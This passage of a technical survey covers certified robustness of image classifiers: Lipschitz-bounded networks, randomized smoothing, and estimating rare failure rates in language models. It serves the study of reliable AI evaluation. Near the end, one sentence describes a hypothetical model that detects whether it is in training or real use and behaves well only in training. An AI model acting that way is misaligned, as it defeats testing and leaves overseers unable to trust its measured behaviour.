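This leads to a certificate in a few steps. Let M be the margin between the top two scores. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the gap between the top score and some other score. Suppose a change δ lowers the top score by a and raises the other by b. The list of scores then moves by at least √(a² + b²), which can't exceed L‖δ‖. For any a and b, a + b ≤ √2 × √(a² + b²), so the gap shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖. The answer therefore can't change as long as

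‖δ‖ < M / (L√2)

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354, or about 90/255. The calculation needs only the scores the network has already produced.

A large margin helps only if L is small. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes both the margin and L 100 times larger, so the radius doesn't change.

Every ordinary convolutional network has some Lipschitz constant, but finding a good upper bound on it is difficult. The simplest method is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, and for a ReLU it is 1. This product can be much too large because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two inputs and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1,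 but the product bound is 4. After ten such pairs the bound is about a million, and a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000007.

### Layers that preserve length

The product bound works much better if every linear layer uses an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. All the constants are then 1, and so is their product. Limiting each layer's largest stretch to 1 isn't enough, because the layer could still shrink other directions. A direction that each layer halves would shrink by a factor of about a million over 20 layers, and the scores would barely respond to changes in that direction. Rotations also show how the two designs differ, since they widen interval bounds but don't change ℓ2 distances.

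Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep a matrix W orthogonal during training:

- Add a penalty for the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This only gets W close to orthogonal, so L isn't exactly known.
- Train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it with a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. The conversion takes extra computation at every training step, but for many of these formulas the user can store the result afterwards.
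- Start with an orthogonal W and change the training algorithm so that each step is a small rotation.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal than plain matrices, and several methods use Fourier transforms to do it. Efficient code can keep the added computing time small. *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with unrestricted convolutions on ImageNet-scale tasks.

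### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with L = 1 gives a valid certificate for every input, but the radius may be close to zero. Certifying a radius ε requires a margin above √2 × ε when L = 1, so 36/255 needs a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 needs a margin of 1.41. One loss penalises any shortfall directly:

loss = max(0, √2 × Lε − M)

Here M is the right label's lead over the best wrong label, which is negative if the network misclassifies the image. If M is 0.15 and the target is 0.2, the loss is 0.05. Once M reaches the target, the loss is zero and the image no longer affects the training. A smoother version subtracts a fixed amount from the right label's score before applying the standard loss, so the right label has to lead by more than that amount. An unrestricted network could lower either loss by scaling up its scores, but a network with L = 1 has to move its decision boundary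 further from the training images.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz bound

In a vision transformer, each token represents a patch of the image. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so larger tokens make the output more sensitive to changes in the input.

Suppose there are three tokens with the values a, 10 and −10, and all the learned matrices equal 1. The first token's new value is an average of the three values, with each value v weighted in proportion to exp(a × v). At a = 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. Near a = 0, the output changes about 67 times as fast as a. If the other tokens are 100 and −100 instead, it changes about 6,667 times as fast. Larger values increase this rate without limit, so no single L works for every input.

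Pixel values have limits, so a finite bound exists for images, but it is probably too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues describe several attempts to redesign attention. One replaces the products with squared distances, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another uses the angle between tokens. It also replaces the usual normalisation step, which can magnify changes without limit when a token's values are almost equal. As far as Brau and colleagues know, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

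### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided both attention and convolutions. Each block of their network does the following:

1. Add a learned number for each position in the image.
2. Mix the channels (the values stored at each position) with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift some of the channels by one position up, down, left or right.
4. Undo the first mixing, apply a second orthogonal matrix and add constants.
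5. Take the absolute value of some of the channels.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so L = 1 for the whole network. The shifts combine information from neighbouring positions. Using them in place of a convolution is less restrictive than it may look, because Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

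They used the third training method above, in which every step is a small rotation. Calculating a rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but for small steps the first few terms of a series approximate it well enough. A correction after each epoch (one pass through the data) removes the accumulated error. A network with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, while an earlier network, BRONet, with 86 million weights, took 10.5 minutes.

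The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. BRO, the type of layer used in BRONet, was the best earlier design.

| Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
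| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's clean accuracy was 5.5 points higher than BRO's, but its certified accuracy at the two larger radii was only slightly more than one point higher. Training on synthetic images raised certified accuracy at those radii much more. Without them, making LipNeXt larger still raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the network overfitted the small training set.

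For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so the two certified figures in a table row come from different networks.

| Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Radius 36/255: clean / certified | Radius 1: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
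| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The improvement is large at radius 1. At 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point above that of BRONet trained with synthetic images, even though LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many weights. LipNeXt might gain from synthetic images here too. These appear to be the highest figures for Lipschitz networks as of late 2026. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues still uses LipNeXt as its example of the newest approach to convolution.

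Scale helps these networks. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, doubling the width twice raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling added three to four points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks. The benefit of scale is consistent with the law of robustness, a theorem stating that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more weights than just fitting it.

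### What the two designs cost

The biggest practical difference is how much computation each certificate takes. A Lipschitz network produces a certificate with every answer in a single run, and the certificate gives a radius for that input instead of a yes or no at one ε. A network from certified training needs a verifier. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked best.

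A deployed system could use faster linear bounds without branch and bound when ε is large, but it would lose many certificates when ε is small. For an earlier MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, linear bounds alone certified 51.4% of the test images and branch and bound raised this to 63.2%, so skipping the search would lose about a fifth of the certificates. At 8/255 the difference was less than a percentage point.

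The certified regions are hard to compare because one method uses ℓ∞ and the other ℓ2. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255, so LipNeXt's 55.8% at that radius is also a certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of almost 2/255. Interval training alone certifies about the same share at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 69%, compared with LipNeXt's 93%. The best mixed methods certify about nine points more than LipNeXt, with a clean accuracy of around 80%. The comparison favors LipNeXt, which had synthetic images and hundreds of millions of weights, but an ℓ2 network is still worth considering when protection is only needed at 2/255. An ℓ2 network no longer works for this purpose at 8/255, because covering the ℓ∞ ball would take an ℓ2 radius of about 443/255.

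Clean accuracy falls quickly as the region grows. The best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. LipNeXt loses about 7 points, and AD-CERT loses about 20 at 2/255. SortNet loses about 45 at 8/255, so it misclassifies almost half of all unaltered images and has few uses despite its proofs.

One can keep an existing network and reject any input for which its margin is too small. With a valid L, this catches every successful attack within the chosen radius. But *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes numerical bounds on L for standard networks as vacuous and instead estimates L near each input, which gives a formal guarantee for only some of the attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ℓ2 radius 0.5, one of the paper's detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images.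 Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, which is still too many for most purposes.

### Weak networks or weak proofs

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy measured under attack is 75%, while AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 36%. Melis and colleagues ran both attacks and verification on their networks, so the gap can be split into steps.

| Network | Measured by | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
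| Best on RobustBench | attack | 75.28% |
| Seven-layer network, adversarial training | attack | 41.99% |
| Same design, AD-CERT | attack | 36.69% |
| Same design, AD-CERT | proof | 35.84% |

A perfect verifier could raise the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points, to 36.69%, because attacks already succeed on the remaining inputs. Certified training lowers accuracy under attack by about 5 points and clean accuracy by about 20. The largest gap by far, 33 points, is between a small network and a record holder that has hundreds of millions of weights and was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

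The immediate cause of the gap is weak networks, but researchers choose small networks and restrictive training in large part because those are what their verifiers can handle. For example, the adversarially trained network in the second row scored 42% under attack, but the verifier proved nothing about the ten images it tried.

The gap is much smaller on easier problems. At 2/255, the same three seven-layer figures are 72.4%, 68.4% and 65.1%, so weak proofs may account for as much as 3 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 94.0% is slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, so at least on handwritten digits, a network can be provably robust without being less robust in practice.

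More data and larger networks might close some of the remaining gap at 8/255. SortNet trained with synthetic images has a certified accuracy of 41.78%, already about the same as the small adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. But SortNet consists largely of fully connected layers, so its computation grows with the square of its width, and Altstidl and colleagues found that larger versions required too much computation to train.

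There is a similar gap for ℓ2 changes. The best network tested by attack scores 87% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 56% at a smaller radius, 108/255 (about 0.42). Loose proofs could explain more of the gap here. A Lipschitz certificate equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the margin falls at the maximum rate the bound allows all the way there. Otherwise the certificate is too small, and the certified figures alone don't show how often that happens.

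## Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing proves robustness for a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The network that labels the copies can have any size or design, whereas Lipschitz networks must restrict every layer to get their certificates. In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only approach that had certified predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs, and it still has much higher certified accuracy there than Lipschitz networks.

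### The algorithm

Smoothing starts from an existing network f, the base classifier, and defines a new classifier g. The answer g(x) is the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added independently to every pixel value of x. Nobody can calculate these frequencies exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate them by sampling:

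1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common label, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A. (The first batch would overstate A's share, because A is the label that happened to win it.)
3. Calculate a lower bound p on A's true share of the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If p is above one half, return A with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

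Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64 in ℓ2 distance.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and the base network f may be as easy to fool as any other network. The attacker may know everything about f and the noise level σ, but can't know which noise samples the system will draw.

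### Why a vote share implies a radius

The full theorem uses the top two labels. Suppose f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and gives each other label with probability at most pB. Then g returns A for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(pA). The algorithm uses this shorter formula even when there are 1,000 classes, since pB can't exceed 1 − pA. The resulting radius is valid but can be much smaller than the one the full formula gives. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can give a positive radius even if pA is below one half. If pA = 0.45, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29, while the shorter one gives no positive radius.

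To see why the theorem holds with two classes, we can look for the f that loses the most A votes when the input changes by a fixed δ. The change moves the centre of the noisy copies from x to x + δ. All we know about f is that A's share was at least pA before the change. The worst f therefore gives label A to a region that has probability pA under the old noise and as little probability as possible under the new noise. This region is made up of the points whose probability density falls by the largest factor when the centre moves. For Gaussian noise, that factor depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ, so the worst region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

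For a half-space the new share is easy to calculate. If pA = 0.9, the boundary is 1.28σ away from x, and the change moves the centre straight towards it. A's share becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Among all base classifiers with a starting vote share of 90%, the lowest possible share at σ = 0.5 is 75% after a change of length 0.3 and 50% after a change of length 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius the vote shares alone can guarantee. For any longer change to the input, some base classifier has the same vote shares but leads g to a different answer. If f is linear, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Real networks aren't linear, so g may be more robust than its certificate shows.

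### How sampling and noise limit the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that A's true share is 100%. If all n copies get label A, the best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

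At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many samples increases the certified radius by only about 0.6σ, so the practical way to certify large radii is to use more noise. But more noise also hides more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 length of about 194, which is about 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example above.

The right amount of noise therefore depends on the radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested one CIFAR-10 system at several noise levels. With σ = 0.25, the system classified 86.6% of clean images correctly and certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it classified 48.0% of clean images correctly and certified 32.2% at radius 0.5 and 19.3% at radius 1.

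Their own method chooses σ separately for each image. A second smoothed classifier makes this choice and certifies that it stays the same within some radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. Their chances of error add up, and computation rises by about 60%. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better at every radius they tested up to 1.5. But the adaptive system also certified 17.0% of images at radius 2, where σ = 0.5 can certify none.

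### Results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useless if f can't recognise noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that smoothing a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0, about the same as guessing. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%. Cohen and colleagues also trained their networks on noisy images.

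Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this training by putting a pretrained diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models learn to recover an image x from mixtures of the form

√α × x + √(1 − α) × noise

where α gets smaller as the noise increases. To match smoothing noise of size σ, the system finds the step of the diffusion model at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α, and removes the noise. It does this in one pass instead of the hundreds of small steps used to generate pictures. One pass takes far less computation, and it also made the classifier more accurate. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra step adds fresh noise and can only destroy information about the original image.

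The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the theorem still applies. By contrast, the diffusion-based purification defences that failed when others retested them had only attack results as evidence of robustness.

The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at five ℓ2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets where the source gives it for that network.

| Source | Noisy copies | Test images | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
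|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 500 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 100 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 56% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |

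(The 2019 paper lists σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy for radius 2, but σ = 0.5 can't certify anything beyond 1.9. The 44% in the table is the figure that Carlini and colleagues give.)

The diffusion denoiser helped most at small radii. The best earlier smoothing methods had reached 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 44.6% at radius 1. At radius 3, however, an earlier method had reached 23.4%, ten points more than the denoiser. Some of the gain at small radii comes from using a much larger classifier trained on extra data.

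When the noise is heavy, the denoiser sometimes fills in an object from the wrong class. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained the classifier further on denoised images, leaving out those that no longer showed the right object. This raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 29.5% to 39.4%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for the noise that made the denoised image hardest to classify, and trained the classifier with that noise.

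Their figures are the highest in the table, but with 100 test images the sampling error is about nine points either way, so 74% at radius 0.5 is not clearly better than 71.1%. The improvement at radius 1.5 is too large to be chance, but most of it doesn't depend on their method, since ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images gave 49% in the same experiment. With σ = 0.5, a certificate at that radius allows f to misclassify at most three of the 10,000 noisy copies.

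In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. Its clean accuracy was 77.4% at the best noise level. A smaller version took 6 seconds per certificate with 10,000 noisy copies, while the diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues took almost four minutes on the same hardware.

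Reported figures can depend heavily on the choice of classifier. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at radius 1.5 on ImageNet, but Lei and colleagues got 28.2% when they ran the method with a classifier of their own choice.

Smoothing achieves much higher accuracy than Lipschitz networks at these radii. At radius 1, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 54.3% and 77.1% for the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificates have no sampling error.

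Many papers also report the average certified radius, which is a poor guide to robustness. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a trivial classifier, such as one that always answers "cat", can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. They also found that training methods that raised the average made networks consistently less robust on hard images.

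### What a certificate costs

The biggest drawback is the amount of computation. In 2019 a certificate for one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images this way would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a label without a certificate requires fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstentions much more common, even within the certified radius, by looking for changes that bring the top two labels close to a tie.

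Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to 50 in 50,000 certificates could be false on average. Taking more samples can make this chance much smaller while reducing the radius only slightly.

Noise also lowers accuracy. Without smoothing, the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labelled 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Smoothing lowered this to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

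Much of the work in 2026 has been on reducing the computation that certificates require. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines on ImageNet but certifies fewer images. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick check that needs one run, plus 50 runs to choose the label. They set the check's threshold on separate images so that the chance of approving an answer that an attack has changed is at most 5%, on average over future inputs. At radius 0.14, the check approved 56% of ImageNet photographs, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70%. The check's guarantee covers every change within the radius, but it holds only on average over images, so it doesn't certify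 any particular image.

Other shortcuts provide no proof. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict the result of the vote. For about a fifth of test images, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one, by roughly 30% on average.

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a formula that treats the network as linear near the input. On CIFAR-10, they report certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1, where ordinary smoothing reached only 21.8% even after training on noisy images. But they used a network trained without noise, and real sampling certified only 8.4% at radius 0 in that setting. For most of the images the formula certifies, a vote over actual noisy copies would not give the right label a majority. Their confidence bound covers errors in sampling from the approximation but not errors in the approximation itself, so these figures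 shouldn't count as certified accuracy.

Their comparison also lists 74.0% at radius 1 for the method in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which adds more noise to some pixels than to others. With uneven noise, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so this figure may not be comparable with the others either.

A seemingly harmless change to the procedure can invalidate the radius. Suppose a system discards noisy copies that look unrealistic and counts votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) shows that vote shares among the kept copies and σ alone don't guarantee any radius, because changing the input can also change which copies are kept. The certificate has to use shares of all the copies, including those discarded. If 100 of 1,000 copies are kept and 95 of them vote for A,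 A's share is 9.5% and the runner-up's is at most 0.5%. Ignoring sampling error, the full formula with σ = 0.5 then gives a radius of 0.32, whereas using A's 95% share of the kept copies would have given 0.82.

### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink as images grow

The ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ change of ε is ε√d, so it grows with the number of input values d. For ε = 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph, the radius needed is 12.2. Since the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

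A different kind of noise can't fix this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered every noise distribution that guarantees an ℓp radius of ε for all base classifiers, where p is greater than 2. They proved that for 99% of the pixels, the average squared noise must be at least of the order of

d^(1 − 2/p) × ε² × (1 − gap)/gap²

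where the gap is the difference between the top two vote shares. For ℓ∞, 2/p is zero, so the typical size of the noise must grow in proportion to ε√d. If the noise stays the same, the certified ε must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found the same kind of limit for noise that is independent across pixels, and showed that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

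These theorems cover only certificates that hold for every base classifier, so a proof that used more information about f could give larger ℓ∞ certificates. Larger pictures can also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels makes √d four times as large, but averaging each 4 × 4 block reduces the noise to a quarter. If the object is recognisable at the lower resolution, the two effects cancel.

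Smoothing is a strong ℓ∞ method on small images when ε is small. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. At that radius, the system of Carlini and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 65.5% and a clean accuracy of 91.2% after fine-tuning. AD-CERT, designed for ℓ∞ changes, certifies about the same share at 2/255 but has a clean accuracy of 79.2%. Smoothing needed large pretrained models and 100,000 runs per image for this result. At 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, smoothing is no longer competitive. The adaptive system of Sun, Mao and Vechev certified 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, while SortNet certified 41.8% at 8/255.

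### Rotations, patches and discrete inputs

The same idea works for other types of change if the noise suits them. Uniform noise works well for ℓ1 distance. Lin and colleagues list 53.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ1 radius 0.5 for a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also gave a general method for deriving certificates from other noise distributions.

For rotations, the system can add noise to the angle instead of the pixels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the winning label has at least 90% of the votes, the same formula gives a radius of 12.8 degrees. The proof also has to allow for rounding and interpolation, because rotating a digital picture twice doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle.

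An attacker who can put a sticker on an object may change the pixels under it by any amount, so a guarantee that covers only a small ℓ2 radius does not help. One defence classifies narrow strips of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and the system uses all 32 strips of four columns, wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide can touch only eight of these strips. At worst, it switches all eight votes from the winner to the runner-up, and each switch cuts the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. This certificate has no sampling error because the system classifies every strip.

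For text and other discrete inputs, the noise can delete words at random. If each copy keeps a word with probability 10%, an attacker who replaces three words affects only the copies that keep at least one of them, or 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. If 90% of copies gave the winning answer, that share can fall to about 63% at worst, which is still a majority, so the answer stays the same. Insertions and deletions need more care because they aren't symmetric. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that if the attacker can insert words, the system has to check deletions from the input it receives, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original.

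## Guarantees on overall accuracy and failure rates

A certificate covers a region around one input. Someone deciding whether to release a system usually also wants to know how often it will fail across all the inputs it will receive. The simplest way to estimate this is to run the system on random inputs and count the failures.

Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester sees no failures in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. So after n clean trials we can say with 95% confidence that

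p ≤ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials, drawn at random from real use, without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 4.6/n with 99% confidence. This works for a system of any size, and the tester doesn't need to know how the system works. But after a million trials without a failure, the rate could still be three in a million, so a system used a billion times a day could fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion trials without a failure, as many as three days of real use.

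The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as in testing, the failure rate in real use is at most k times the rate in testing. This is reassuring if k is 2, but an attacker who finds one bad input can send it every time, which may make it trillions of times more likely than in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, mention an even harder case, in which a model checks its input for signs of whether it is in training or in real use, and behaves well only in training.

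### Random changes and worst-case changes

Sampling is well suited to random damage, such as sensor noise, because no attacker chooses the change. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sampling to compare 13 training methods across 229 networks. It took the images each network classified correctly, added random noise, and measured how often the classification stayed correct.

The table gives their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.03 changes each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.03, or nearly 8/255. The random-noise score covers only images that the network originally got right, while accuracy under AutoAttack covers all images. The last two columns therefore show the noise scores multiplied by clean accuracy, which makes them comparable with accuracy under AutoAttack.

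| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, correct images only | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Mixed (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

The noise-trained network kept 99.1% of its correct answers under random changes, but AutoAttack made it misclassify every image. Even with ordinary training, about 90% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly in at least 99% of their noisy copies.

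The paper's conclusion that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes "for free" holds for the score it uses, which does not count the loss of clean accuracy. At noise of 0.03, the ordinary network's accuracy over all images is nine percentage points higher than the PGD-trained network's. The PGD-trained network becomes more accurate than the noise-trained one only at heavier noise, somewhere between 0.08 and 0.1. AT-PR searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors and trains on it. It does better than PGD on everything in the table except AutoAttack, but it took 160 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for ordinary training.

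### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure happens once in a billion inputs, a tester limited to 65,000 runs will almost certainly not see it. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked whether such a tester could still estimate the failure's probability.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. A language model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Wu and Hilton took the highest-scoring token as the model's output, and counted it as a "failure" if it was one particular target token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or random English words, with each token drawn independently of the others. For each distribution, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked up to 256 target tokens with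 probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the failure is common, and corrects for this by giving each input x a weight:

probability of failure = average over x drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0) ]

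Here p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution. Suppose a model fails only when two particular tokens appear in two particular places, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true failure rate is one in a million. If we raise both probabilities to one half, a quarter of the samples fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.000004, which is again one in a million. A few dozen samples are enough to get close to this value.

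The hard part is finding a good q. One version uses gradients to find the tokens that raise the target's score and makes them more likely at each position separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Both have to find inputs on which the model fails. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search would find an input that gives a chosen output, although it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

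Activation extrapolation can estimate a failure rate without finding an input that causes the failure. It records the network's internal values just before the final scores for n random inputs, and splits each set of values into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every a with every b and counts how many of the n² artificial cases produce the target token. For example, 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion cases. If both parts contribute equally to the failure, about 30,000 runs are enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event. But the method assumes that a and b are independent, and uncorrelated values can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, so the independence assumption was probably causing much of the error.

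The table converts their average squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into typical factors. A factor of 5 means that the estimate is typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
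| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

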